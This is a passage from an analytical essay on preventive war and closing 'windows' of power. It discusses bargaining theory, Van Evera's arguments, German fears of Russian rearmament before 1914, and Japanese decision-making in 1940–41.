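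Governments may also care more about staying in office than about the country's share of the prize. Powell shows how this can prevent a deal that would be good for the country. If a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, the country would gain from any deal that gives it more than 54 per cent. Its opponent should be willing to concede up to 64 per cent.

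Now suppose that the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power after a settlement and an 80 per cent chance after a victory, and that whichever faction is out of power receives only a fifth of the country's resources. The ruling faction would need about 73 per cent of the prize to prefer a settlement, more than the opponent will concede. The commitment problem here is between the two domestic factions, because the opposition cannot credibly promise to treat the current rulers well if it takes power. A historian could easily mistake such a war for a response to a foreign threat, especially if the government describes it that way.

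### When the shift itself is negotiable

States can bargain over some sources of power, such as territory, more easily than over economic growth. The dispute at Munich in 1938 was partly about Czechoslovak territory, which affected the military balance. A state that gives up such territory will be weaker in the next dispute and may then have to give up more, so it seems that the state should fight at once.

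Powell reports a 1996 result by Fearon that partly contradicts this. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two states never fight, because the rising state takes a little at a time and always leaves its opponent as well off accepting as fighting. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, for example when the land conceded includes a mountain pass. Powell calculates that the jump has to be fairly large if war is destructive. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning must increase by at least 0.25. He considers jumps of that size less plausible than small ones.

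In the earlier example, the rising state gets a war worth 3 to it if its power grows by 0.3 in one step, but a peace worth 5 if the growth takes six years or more. It therefore also has a strong reason to slow its own rise, provided that it can control the pace and the declining state can check what it is doing. Governments have little control over the pace of economic growth, but they choose whether to build weapons.

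In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from this difference. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which a rival can try to deter. A declining state that sees a weapons programme before it is finished can threaten to attack, and the threat is credible because the state prefers war to letting the programme succeed. In the example, the rising state would get 3 from that war and 5 from leaving the balance alone, so it does not build the weapons. Clear information about a dangerous programme should therefore prevent both the power shift and the war.

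This changes if the rising state could finish the programme in secret, because it would then keep half the prize this year and 80 per cent every year afterwards, which is worth 7.7 before the cost of the weapons. The declining state knows the rising state has this incentive and may attack without proof of a programme. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

Suppose the declining state will learn next year whether the programme exists, and the rising state's offers reveal nothing in the meantime. Its choice today depends on the expected fall in its chance of winning, which is 0.3 multiplied by the probability that the programme exists. This fall exceeds the threshold of 0.056 once that probability is above roughly 18 per cent. A one-in-five suspicion is therefore enough to cause war, and if that estimate is accurate, four out of five such attacks will hit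 a country that had no programme. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that states are more likely to attack countries that are not arming when preventive attacks are more effective.

They present their argument as giving commitment problems a smaller role and imperfect information a larger one, but these wars probably depend on both. A secret weapon would be much less frightening if its owner could credibly promise never to exploit it, and the lack of such a promise matters less if the other side can see the programme and deter it. The argument also applies less well to ordinary economic growth, because a threat of war is unlikely to persuade a state to stay poor.

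For weapons programmes, though, it means inspections do not have to remove all doubt. In the example, reducing the suspicion from one half to one tenth would make peace feasible again. The rising state would still have to concede about 77 per cent of the prize that year, instead of 50, to compensate its rival for the remaining risk.

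## How windows cause war without a planned attack

In the bargaining model, a declining state compares war with peace and chooses war. Many wars start less deliberately, after a threat that went too far or talks that ended too early. Van Evera argues that windows make these wars more likely too.

This is why he thinks the rising state's reason to wait does not fully offset the declining state's reason to hurry. The rising state cannot keep the peace alone. The declining state must also trust its promises and give diplomacy time, and the rising state must be open about what it wants, but a window makes all of these less likely.

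He describes six effects besides preventive attack. Some of them could have other causes, since stressed or incompetent leaders also rush decisions and misjudge their opponents. Comparing how the two sides behave is one way to tell these explanations apart. A crisis puts both governments under stress, and an incompetent government may blunder whether it is rising or declining. If a window is responsible, the declining state should hurry and take risks while the rising state tries to delay.

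### Riskier diplomacy

A government that doesn't want war fears it less if the alternative is a steadily worsening position. It may therefore make threats that it would otherwise consider too dangerous, and these can lead to war if its opponent refuses to back down. Bethmann Hollweg took this kind of risk in 1914, when he favoured crushing Serbia even though doing so might bring in Russia and its allies.

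Leaders in this position may also use a crisis to test an opponent's intentions. They reason that an opponent willing to fight now would have fought later anyway, and that it is better to find out while their own side is still strong. Japanese officials argued this way in September 1941, writing that if the United States rejected their terms, Japan should conclude that the Americans meant "to bring Japan to her knees".

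Imposing harsh terms on a country, or attacking its ally, is a bad test of whether it plans to start a war later, because a country with no such plan may also reject the terms or defend the ally. The test can therefore cause a war that would otherwise never have happened, and the leaders who ran it may then believe they were right about the country's plans.

Incompetence could explain some of this recklessness, but it doesn't explain why leaders say that a war now would be better than a war in two years. A more serious rival explanation is that strong states take more risks whether or not they expect to stay strong. American policy in the early 1950s became bolder as the military balance improved, which fits both this explanation and window theory.

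### Distrust, fear and concealment

The commitment problem can stop governments from trying to negotiate. In the 1930s, Arab leaders in Palestine feared that the Zionists would break any agreement once the Jewish population had grown. According to Van Evera, the Zionist leader David Ben-Gurion later agreed with their argument. The rising side may also put off talks until it can get better terms. President Nasser of Egypt rejected an American peace plan in 1969 partly because he did not want to negotiate from a weaker position.

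Stress and incompetence are poor explanations for the distrust, because it is reasonable. Ordinary hostility is a better explanation, since enemies tend to distrust each other whether or not the balance of power is shifting. But hostility alone would not make people worry specifically about what the other side will do after it has grown, which was the reason the Arab leaders gave.

Windows also make governments expect war. A rising state normally benefits from waiting, but it may strike or mobilise first if it knows that its rival is considering a preventive attack and believes that moving first brings an advantage. Van Evera gives the example of Russia in July 1914, whose generals believed that Germany wanted war before Russia completed its arms programme.

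Rival explanations fit this case fairly well. Russian leaders also had exaggerated reports of German mobilisation, and a frightened or badly informed government might have reacted to those reports without considering the arms programme. The effect also depends on a belief that moving first brings an advantage, so a window can't be its only cause.

Rising states have a reason to hide their grievances while they are still weak. Hitler did this in his early speeches about peace, and in 1895 Baron Hayashi advised Japan to "keep perfectly quiet" while it gathered strength and waited for its opportunity. Hiding grievances makes war more likely later, because states can't settle disputes or correct misunderstandings that one side conceals, and countries that might have joined forces to deter the rising state do so too late.

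Stress can hardly explain a policy that a government follows patiently for years. But any state planning a surprise attack will hide its intentions, whether rising or declining. Concealment is therefore evidence of a window only if it begins well before the attack and ends once the state feels safe.

### Hurried diplomacy

Van Evera distinguishes two ways a declining state's haste can cause war. The two sides may run out of time to reach an agreement, or one side may not have time to give a clear warning, so the other underestimates its willingness to fight.

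The Anglo-French war of 1756–63 is his main example of talks cut short. Britain and France both claimed the Ohio Valley in North America, and the 1748 treaty that ended their previous war had not settled who owned it. In early 1755 Britain sent two battalions under General Braddock to drive the French out. French leaders decided they had to send reinforcements before war began, because the British navy was twice the size of theirs and would close the Atlantic once it did. That May they sent six battalions aboard a third of their battle fleet, with the ships' guns removed for the crossing.

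This gave Britain a brief chance to destroy the ships while they were disarmed, and gave its leaders reason to fear that France would become the stronger power in North America if the troops arrived. In June Admiral Boscawen attacked, but he captured only two of the 18 ships. Van Evera, in *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, observes that the two governments opened these last windows unwittingly, by sending troops. He also thinks the talks were close to success, and that French leaders were just discovering that false intelligence had caused much of the quarrel.

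He bases his account of the misunderstanding on a 1968 article by the historian Patrice Higonnet. Clayton (1981), in *The Duke of Newcastle, The Earl of Halifax, and the American Origins*, argues that Higonnet used the wrong set of letters and therefore misjudged the priorities of the Duke of Newcastle, a leading British minister. Newcastle wrote as early as 1750 that Britain had to support its claims in Nova Scotia "Whatever is the Consequence". If Clayton is right, the two countries had a real conflict over territory, and more time for talks might only have made that clearer.

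The talks may also have failed for other reasons. Each government thought the other would see willingness to negotiate as weakness. Much of London's information came from Robert Dinwiddie, who governed Virginia and belonged to a company with a large land grant in the disputed valley. He falsely reported that the French had crossed the mountains to the east and were preparing a general invasion.

Lack of warning is a less likely cause, at least on the British side. According to *World War Zero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the French ambassador had told Britain that France would treat any hostile act by British ships as an act of war. Haste is a good explanation for the naval clash but a weaker one for the war, since fighting in the valley had begun in May 1754, a year before the French fleet sailed, and formal war came almost a year after Boscawen's attack.

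Britain conceded the main American demand a few weeks too late to prevent the War of 1812. However, it is not clear why the window that Napoleon had opened would have forced the Americans to decide in those particular weeks. News also took weeks to cross the Atlantic, which could have caused the same mistake without any window. The American government had hidden how close it was to declaring war because it feared that Britain would strike first. A clear warning might have brought the concession sooner. If so, the fear of a first strike did at least as much harm as the window.

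Van Evera uses the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 to illustrate both kinds of haste. Stalin was in a hurry to get his bases, so he broke off talks soon after they began and attacked on 30 November, before the Finns realised that refusing him would mean war. Van Evera thinks that with more time they would have conceded enough to prevent it.

He may be right, but a government can deliver an ultimatum in a day, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why the Finns did not understand the threat. Clumsy Soviet diplomacy or wishful thinking in Finland would explain it about as well. The Finns might have refused even if the threat had been clear, because giving up bases would have left them weaker when the next demand came.

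### Korea and Cuba

In Korea in 1950, one window led to another. On 15 September, American-led forces landed at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, and routed it. They had a good chance of destroying it, but only if they pursued it before it regrouped. Between 24 and 27 September, President Truman decided to send troops into North Korea, before China had clearly said that it would fight.

The American advance then led China to attack sooner than planned. Mao had intended to set up a defensive line across North Korea, build up his forces and attack after about six months. But the Americans were overrunning the positions he wanted to defend, so he attacked on 26 November, less than two months after deciding to intervene. This left the Chinese and American governments little time to find out what each other would accept.

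Haste is a good explanation for Truman's decision in September, but not for the advance into North Korea in October. China made an explicit threat on 3 October, and the Americans crossed into North Korea four days later, although their orders allowed the advance only if there was no such threat. The Americans thought China was bluffing, which looks more like misjudgement than lack of time. Van Evera also mentions that anti-communist politics at home may have pushed Truman into taking risks.

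After mid-October China stopped giving warnings, apart from one vague statement, and hid its troops. General MacArthur, who commanded the advance, believed in mid-November that there were at most 70,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea, when there were at least 260,000. Van Evera admits that window theory does not predict this concealment. The Americans' position was improving as they advanced, so under the theory they should have hidden their intentions, not China. He thinks China kept quiet because MacArthur's scattered forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack. That vulnerability gave China a first-move advantage, which probably accounts for more of the American defeat than the window does.

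American leaders had more time to think in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. From 16 to 18 October, most of them found the case for an air attack on the Soviet missiles in Cuba compelling. Opinion turned against it only on 19 and 20 October. On the 19th they worked out the naval quarantine that President Kennedy adopted. His advisers did not see until the 26th that a promise not to invade Cuba might resolve the crisis. Kennedy's brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide on the first day, they might have chosen a much riskier policy.

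The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a few days can matter a great deal. It also suggests that stress alone doesn't explain the other wars, because the Americans were under enormous stress in 1962 and still avoided war. But they also faced a closing window, since Soviet crews were getting the missiles ready to fire, and they still took several days to decide. Evidently, a government that is determined to think first can do so even as its window closes. It probably helped that the Americans could deliberate in secret, without having to respond publicly at once.

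### Disputes after the power shift

The danger of war can continue after the shift in power ends. A state that has become stronger may feel entitled to more territory or influence, while the weakened state still holds what it gained when it was strong. Before the First World War, for example, many Germans thought their country deserved an empire to match its new power, and the other powers refused to give way.

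The bargaining model does not explain why such a dispute would end in war, because the weaker state should do better by conceding a share that matches the new balance. Van Evera suggests that it might refuse because it fears that one concession will encourage others to make demands, or because its government cannot decide what to give up. The second reason is arguably a form of incompetence, so his account here partly relies on the rival explanation. The stronger state's demands might also come from simple ambition, which greater strength makes easier to act on.

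The political scientist Robert Gilpin claimed that no rising state has ever accepted the old order, and that no declining dominant state has willingly given up its position. Even if that is true, war can be avoided, as it was when the United States overtook Britain.

### When windows favour peace

Allies and rearmament can make a window less dangerous. So can the absence of a serious dispute, because a government that doesn't expect a war later gains nothing by fighting one early.

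A rising state may also delay war until the dispute has faded. Some American officials tried to delay a conflict with Japan in 1941, although they wanted to be stronger when it came. Delay prevents war only if the dispute fades, and a declining state that sees its rival arming in the meantime may become more anxious to attack.

Van Evera believes these favourable conditions are rare because he found many more cases in which windows went with risky policies. But the selection effect in his evidence applies here too. Reviewing Van Evera's book, Stam (2001) judged that it set out its hypotheses successfully but was less successful in testing them on a small set of cases.

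A declining state can also use its remaining leverage to get a settlement, even though its rival may later break it. Two panels of advisers urged President Eisenhower to do this while the United States still had nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union. A closing window may therefore lead some governments to start talks and others to abandon them. As in the bargaining model, settling early makes most sense when the rising state can immediately hand over most of what it offers.

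## Germany and Russian rearmament before 1914

Writers on window theory argue most about the First World War, because so many German leaders talked about Russia's growing strength before it began. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary, its main ally, to attack Serbia in response, although Russia was likely to defend the Serbs. Less than six weeks after the murder, all the European great powers except Italy were at war.

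### The military timetable

France and Russia had been allies since 1894, so Germany expected to fight both, and it could not beat them at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until the beginning of 1906, and his successor Helmuth von Moltke therefore planned to defeat one and then the other. In 1914 seven of Germany's eight armies went west and one stayed to hold East Prussia. Moltke hoped to defeat France in about six weeks and then send most of his troops back across Germany by rail to fight Russia.

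According to *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (The American Interest, 2014), Schlieffen and his followers thought Germany had to win quickly, partly because it lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia.

All this depended on Russia being slow. Russian reservists had to travel much further than German ones, over a thinner railway network, and in Schlieffen's time the Germans could hope to finish in France at about the moment the main Russian armies were ready. Every new railway line towards the frontier made that less likely. Approximate figures show how much time was at stake if the French campaign took 42 days:

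| | Days for Russia to assemble its main armies | Days left before Germany finished in France |
|---|---|---|
| Schlieffen's time | About 40 | 2 |
| 1914 | About 30 | 12 |
| 1917, as planned | 18 | 24 |

Historians differ on how long Russia needed to mobilise, partly because some count until reservists report for duty and others until whole armies are in position. But mobilisation was clearly getting faster. In 1910 Russia could send roughly 250 trains a day to its western frontier. By 1914 it could send about 360, and it planned for 560 by 1917.

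France financed much of the planned improvement. At the end of 1913 it agreed to let Russia borrow up to 2.5 billion francs in Paris over five years, on condition that Russia built railways the two general staffs wanted. French generals feared the German timetable that Moltke relied on, and they wanted an early Russian attack to draw German troops away from France. Russia had already promised to deploy 800,000 men against Germany by the fifteenth day of mobilization.

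Russia was also enlarging its army. Its Great Programme would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army, an increase of about 40 per cent, and many more guns. The expansion was due to finish in 1917 and would have made Russia's peacetime army roughly twice the size of Germany's. But the programme became law only in the summer of 1914, and Russia had hardly begun the railways, so the German generals were worrying about Russia's future army.

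Dong Sun Lee argues that the Schlieffen Plan itself shaped Germany's motive for preventive war against Russia. The same railways would have alarmed Germany much less if it had had a different plan. After 1871 the elder Moltke came to prefer holding the short, fortified border with France while making a limited attack in the east. A Russian army that arrived twelve days sooner would have made that campaign harder without ruining it. But in 1913 his nephew, the younger Moltke, stopped updating the General Staff's alternative plan for sending most of the army east. This left Germany with only the plan that Russia's railways threatened.

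Germany could have responded by enlarging its own army further. It called up only a little over half of its eligible young men, while France called up more than four-fifths. Late in 1912 the General Staff asked for three additional army corps, but the Prussian war ministry refused, partly because it feared that rapid growth would mean recruiting middle-class officers and working-class soldiers whose loyalty it doubted. The army law of 1913 still added well over 100,000 men. Part of Germany's expected decline therefore resulted from its own government's choices.

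### What German leaders said

The best-known early statement comes from a meeting on 8 December 1912, often called the war council. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just learned that Britain would not stand by while Germany crushed France, and he summoned Moltke and the heads of the navy. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was not there. Admiral Müller, the chief of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, attended and wrote in his diary that Moltke considered war unavoidable and thought "the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy ministry, asked for an eighteen-month delay because the navy had not finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest ships.

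The canal reopened in June 1914, eighteen months later. The historian John Röhl and others have therefore argued that the meeting postponed a war that German leaders then started on schedule. Müller's diary, written at the time by someone in the room, is good evidence for what Moltke wanted, but Müller himself thought the meeting had achieved practically nothing, which makes the diary poor evidence for a schedule. Moltke was also asking for war before the Great Programme existed, so the 1917 deadline can't have been his original reason, even if it later became his best argument.

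By the spring of 1914 that argument was common in the General Staff. Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, wrote in a May memorandum that Germany's prospects in a European war were still very favourable but would not stay so for long. At about the same time Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, head of the foreign office, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He said he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still more or less win, and asked Jagow to conduct policy with an early war in mind. Jagow says he refused.

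Historians know of that conversation only because Jagow wrote it down later. He had a reason to shift blame onto Moltke, who died in 1916. But Waldersee's memorandum makes the account plausible, and the account also reflects badly on Jagow himself, who admitted that Moltke's confidence in victory had influenced him in July.

Jagow's own views are easier to establish. On 18 July 1914 he wrote to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, that Russia was not yet ready to fight but would be in a few years. By then, he wrote, it would have its Baltic fleet and strategic railways, and it would crush Germany with its numbers. Jagow added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not back away if a fight came. He still hoped that any war would involve only Austria and Serbia. The letter is probably the most useful single statement because it is contemporary and first-hand,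 although Jagow was also trying to persuade a sceptical ambassador.

The evidence for Bethmann Hollweg's thinking is weaker. His secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded in his diary for early July that the chancellor was deeply pessimistic about Russia, which he saw growing and weighing on Germany like a nightmare. The record is second-hand, and historians have disputed whether Riezler wrote it at the time. The entries for July and August 1914 are on loose sheets, while the others are in bound notebooks, so Riezler may have revised them after the war.

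In 1918, after losing office, Bethmann Hollweg told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that the war had in a sense been preventive. He said the generals had advised that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. This account is retrospective and second-hand, since Haussmann wrote it down. With the war going badly, Bethmann Hollweg may well have preferred to remember military advice that had left him no choice. But his account agrees with what Jagow wrote before the war.

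Taken together, the records leave little doubt that German leaders saw a window. They differ about what the leaders wanted to do with it.

### Did Germany want a war or only risk one?

Mombauer argues in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, using newly found documents, that German decision-makers knowingly risked war to improve their country's deteriorating position. Some of the military went further and wanted "war for war's sake". They argued that Germany would soon have no real chance of winning a war against its neighbours.

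The political scientist Dale Copeland goes much further. He thinks the civilian leaders wanted a major war too, and that they manoeuvred throughout July to bring one about while making Russia look responsible. Germany did reject the British foreign secretary's proposal for a conference in late July, and it did very little to slow Austria down until the last days of the crisis.

Other historians think Bethmann Hollweg was gambling on a local success. If Austria defeated Serbia quickly and Russia did nothing, Germany would have saved its ally and perhaps split Russia from France. If Russia fought, war would at least have come while Germany could win it. Riezler's diary describes roughly this calculation, and Jagow's letter fits it. So does Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour on the night of 29–30 July. Once he learned that Britain would probably fight, he sent telegrams urging Austria to stop at Belgrade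 and accept mediation. If he simply wanted a European war, he had no reason to send them except to deflect blame for it.

Moltke was meanwhile pressing Austria to mobilise against Russia at once. Berlin was giving its ally opposite advice on the same day, so Germany probably had two policies rather than one. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. After that, Moltke's timetable ruled out the local war the chancellor had hoped for, because each day that Germany waited while Russia mobilised used up time the army needed in France. This short-term window left German leaders almost no time to back out of a risk that the long-term window had made them willing to take.

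In *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and accepted war as a way to do it. He relied heavily on a list of war aims that Bethmann Hollweg approved on 9 September 1914, which included a weakened France, a dependent Belgium and an economic union in central Europe under German leadership. In a later book he argued that Germany had been preparing for such a war since the meeting of December 1912. If he is right, fear of Russia explains the timing at most, and the window was an argument for a war that Germany wanted for other reasons.

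Gerhard Ritter, Fischer's leading opponent, saw a frightened government that had let its generals' plans limit its choices. The September list does not settle which of them was right, since governments often find new aims once a war has started and seems to be going well. Fischer's critics have the stronger case about a plan dating from 1912, but he was right that a government can feel threatened and greedy at once. Germany could have looked for a compromise over Serbia if it had wanted only to be safe, but a government that wanted to be the strongest power on the continent would find Russia's growth intolerable even if Russia never attacked.

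According to the academic review forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war, but says this would not show that Germany was primarily to blame if its rivals were also thinking in terms of preventive war. He finds many parallels in Russian and French thinking.

### Why not in 1905, or 1909, or 1912?

Germany's advantage over Russia was much greater in 1905 than in 1914, so the fear of losing it does not easily explain why Germany went to war when it did. In 1905 Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet and beat the Russian army in Manchuria, while revolution spread through Russia. France had no useful ally on the continent. Germany also had an excuse for war, because it was in a dispute with France over Morocco, but it settled for a conference.

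One possible explanation for why Germany did not attack in 1905 is that its leaders had an opportunity but expected little danger afterward, since Russia looked likely to stay weak for years. Some of them hoped to win Russia over rather than fight it, and that July the Kaiser persuaded Tsar Nicholas II to sign a defensive alliance, which Russian ministers later blocked. Levy's point that very good odds can reduce the temptation to attack also applies here.

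This explanation works, but it makes the theory less impressive. A country as large as Russia was likely to recover, and that prospect was the whole reason to attack while it was weak. German leaders evidently gave little thought to the balance of power ten years ahead. If governments notice their decline only when it is well advanced, they will tend to attack after their best chance has passed, which a government weighing its options carefully would not do.

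In 1908–09 Austria annexed Bosnia, which it already occupied, and Serbia and Russia protested. Germany backed Austria and told Russia to accept the annexation. Russia was still too weak to refuse. Moltke had promised the Austrians support if Russia intervened, and he later regretted the missed chance for war. But a state has less reason to exploit a temporary advantage by attacking when its rival gives way, and the German government had obtained what it wanted without fighting.

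The next crisis, in 1911, was again about Morocco, where Germany's ally Austria had no interests to defend. Bethmann Hollweg did not think Morocco was worth starting a war against France, and probably Britain, without being sure that Austria would fight.

The Balkan wars of 1912–13 are the harder case because they closely resemble July 1914. Serbia was expanding, and Austria considered attacking it. Russian support for Serbia could have turned this into a European war, and Moltke already wanted one. But Germany restrained Austria. In February 1913 even Moltke advised Conrad von Hötzendorf, his Austrian counterpart, to wait until the other side was clearly the aggressor, because he thought the German public would not otherwise support the war.

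In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and the historian William Mulligan compare the July crisis with these earlier ones. They treat the shift of power towards Russia as part of the explanation for the war, but that shift had been under way for years and cannot alone explain why war came in the summer of 1914. Circumstances in the Balkans and in Vienna had also changed.

One of these changes was that Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan wars, which worsened Austria's position and gave Germany more reason to fear for its only dependable great-power ally. Franz Ferdinand had been one of the strongest opponents of war with Serbia in Vienna, and his murder removed that opposition and supplied a justification for war. Because the quarrel was Austria's, Germany could be confident that Austria would fight from the start. Bethmann Hollweg had also lost some of his hope of keeping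 Britain neutral, because a spy in the Russian embassy in London had told Berlin that Britain and Russia were discussing naval cooperation.

In December 1912 Germany could expect to be stronger in eighteen months, with a larger army and a wider Kiel Canal. By the summer of 1914 it had most of the new troops and the canal was open. France had lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, but its extra recruits were still inexperienced. Germany was therefore close to a peak in relative strength, between the completion of its own programme and the completion of Russia's. This peak explains why war came in 1914 better than a steady decline does, because a steady decline would have made any earlier year more attractive.

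Hindsight makes many causes point to 1914. If Austria had attacked Serbia in 1912, historians could have pointed to Serbia's victories, Moltke's eagerness and the recovery of the Russian army. It is fairly safe to say that the window made German leaders more willing to take risks in 1914 than before, but much less certain that it would have led to war in 1914 or 1915 without the murder in Sarajevo.

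### Everyone's favoured year

In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If the balance was moving towards Russia and France, those two should have wanted to wait. He sees this paradox as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory and other rationalist explanations of war. According to a notice from his research institute (SIWPS, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*), he explains it by alliance anxieties and domestic political conditions, which affected each power's strategic calculations.

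The French position shows how this could happen. France gained from Russia's growth only if Russia fought on its side. Russia was almost certain to do so in a war that started over Serbia, but perhaps not in one over a Franco-German quarrel. French governments also had to worry about the three-year service law, which the left campaigned against in the spring 1914 elections. So France could expect its alliance to grow stronger on paper and still think the alliance might never be so united again.

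Russia had similar worries about France. President Raymond Poincaré promised firm support when he visited St Petersburg in July 1914, but later French leaders might offer less. Austria was growing weaker relative to Serbia and could count on German help at the time. The powers judged their positions by different measures, so each could reasonably expect to lose some advantage.

A government may not want war even in a year when conditions favour it. Russian ministers knew that their army would be much stronger in 1917. For them, 1914 was favourable only compared with fighting later without France, or after abandoning Serbia. Germany still had the clearest military reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917.

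### How Russia behaved as the target

The Russians knew what the Germans were thinking because German newspapers were printing it. In March 1914 the *Kölnische Zeitung*, a paper with close ties to the German foreign office, published a report from St Petersburg predicting that Russia would be ready for war in the autumn of 1917. In the bitter newspaper quarrel that followed, the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, inspired articles boasting that Russia was already prepared. The articles may have been meant to deter Germany, but they also confirmed what Moltke had been telling his government.

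Before July 1914, Russia had put off war, as a rising state should. It accepted the annexation of Bosnia in 1909, and in November 1912 Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister, talked the Tsar out of a partial mobilisation against Austria. In *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), Levy and Mulligan examine why Russia did not give way again in July 1914, when its rearmament was only three years from completion.

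Russia had at least two reasons not to buy time by making a concession. Its leaders remembered their retreat in 1909 as a humiliation, and it had helped persuade them to rearm. Also, if Austria crushed Serbia, the troops Austria kept in the south would be free to face Russia, so a concession would itself have slowed Russia's rise. In the bargaining model's terms, Austria was demanding something that would alter the next round of bargaining.

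The Russians also came to think that another concession would not gain them any time. When the council of ministers met on 24 July, Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, argued that past concessions had not made Germany more moderate and that firmness now offered the better chance of peace. Sukhomlinov said that the army was unfinished but had improved enough to justify a firm policy. These accounts come from the memoirs of Peter Bark, the finance minister, so they were written after the events. If they are accurate, Germany's preventive thinking had weakened Russia's caution, on which a peaceful power shift depended, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to be patient.

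Russia might have tried to reassure Germany by offering to build the railways more slowly, but neither government seems to have considered such a bargain. France was paying for the lines so that Russia could attack sooner. A Russian promise to delay them would have left France exposed and damaged the alliance on which Russia's safety depended.

### Was the window real?

Russia was growing stronger. It had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million, its industry was expanding quickly, and by 1914 it had the money and legal authority for a much larger army. The German generals were correct in the narrow sense that Moltke could not have kept to his war plan if Russia had completed this expansion.

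They were less reliable about what an army of that size could do. Russia was short of trained officers and heavy guns. A German army corps had 160 guns in 1914, while a Russian one had 108. More than 100,000 workers were on strike in St Petersburg that July, and no one could be sure that the country would remain stable until 1917. Germany also had unused manpower it could draw on to answer the Great Programme.

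The fighting gives a better test. Russian troops crossed into East Prussia in strength on 17 August, the eighteenth day of their mobilisation and long before Germany could defeat France. So the danger Moltke expected in 1917 had partly arrived in 1914. But the single German army left in the east encircled one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg and took about 90,000 prisoners. In September the French and British stopped the main German advance on the Marne. Germany had more success defending its own territory than in the attack on which its war plan depended.

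Van Evera (1984) thinks this was predictable. Machine guns, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. Bethmann Hollweg expected a "brief storm". The political science site Good Authority argues that all the continental powers planned to attack at once because they thought attack was the best defence, though each would have been better off tactically on the defensive. A belief in easy conquest would have made Germany's window look larger than it was.

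Moltke does not fit this account perfectly. He had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be a long struggle between whole peoples, and he wanted it anyway. Some German generals may have understood the strength of the defence fairly well but found it hard to accept that it meant Germany could no longer win any great war. That would be a different mistake from underestimating machine guns, and better information about tactics would not have corrected it.

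Germany held out for more than four years against a larger coalition than the one it had feared, so it could probably still have defended itself against Russia in 1917, provided that it was willing to stay on the defensive. Russia's collapse that year, when it was supposed to become unbeatable, is weaker evidence. Three years of war contributed greatly to the collapse, so it reveals little about how strong Russia would have been at peace.

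The strongest case for a real window rests on the weakness of Austria-Hungary, which had a smaller, poorer army and nationalities that were often hostile to one another. Germany's defences would not have saved Austria-Hungary from a stronger Russia and a larger Serbia, and without its ally Germany would have been alone. But war was a dangerous way to protect such a weak ally. By mid-September 1914 the Austrians had lost roughly 400,000 men fighting the Russians in Galicia.

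## Other wars attributed to closing windows

Van Evera's three test cases were Japan, Nazi Germany and the United States in the early 1950s, which he chose partly because good records survive of what their leaders thought. He did not include 1914. He lacked the data to compare rates of war, so he examined whether governments that saw a window behaved and argued as his theory predicts.

### What the test looks for

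Van Evera argues that windows lead to risky diplomacy and rushed decisions, among other effects. If he is right, governments that expect a large shift in power should show these effects more than other governments do, and more as their windows grow. Their leaders should also give the shift in power as their reason for acting, and the officials who see the largest window should argue hardest for drastic action.

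Van Evera gives most weight to evidence that no other theory would predict. He finds that Japan and Germany behaved and argued as the window theory predicts, but he reports a comparison between officials only for the American case, which did not end in war. That comparison is useful because officials in one government face the same enemy at the same time, but it can't rule out that people who already want a war persuade themselves that the window is large.

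### Japan, 1940–41

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and wanted an Asian empire that could supply it with raw materials. The war in Europe left much of the region open to attack. After Germany defeated France and the Netherlands in 1940, they could no longer protect their colonies in Indochina and the East Indies. Britain needed its forces against Germany, and in the spring of 1941 the United States moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union that June made a Soviet attack on Japan from the north less likely.

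Japanese planners knew that their naval advantage in the Pacific was temporary, and the Americans expected to finish reinforcing the Philippines in early 1942. In July 1941 the United States stopped selling Japan oil, leaving it with stocks for two years at most. Japanese planners also wanted to begin any attack to the south in winter, when the Soviet Union could not take advantage of it.

Japanese leaders often talked about this window. In July 1940 the army general staff wanted to act before the European war ended, because it expected British and American pressure to increase afterward. After the embargo, Japanese leaders argued more from fear. Hideki Tojo, the general who became prime minister in October 1941, told his colleagues that Japan's forces would have no oil in two years. He feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it did nothing.

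Japan's leaders also decided in a great hurry. In early September they set a deadline of 10 October. They missed it, but the pressure to decide continued. On 23 October the army chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, objected to further analysis, saying "We can't devote four or five days to study". A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. Van Evera found no sign that the leaders ever seriously discussed at these meetings whether Japan could win.

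Haste also damaged the negotiations. In mid-October Tojo's predecessor, Prince Konoye, thought a compromise with the United States was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange. Tojo also feared that the Americans would use an agreement to gain strength and attack later, which is the commitment problem a declining state faces.

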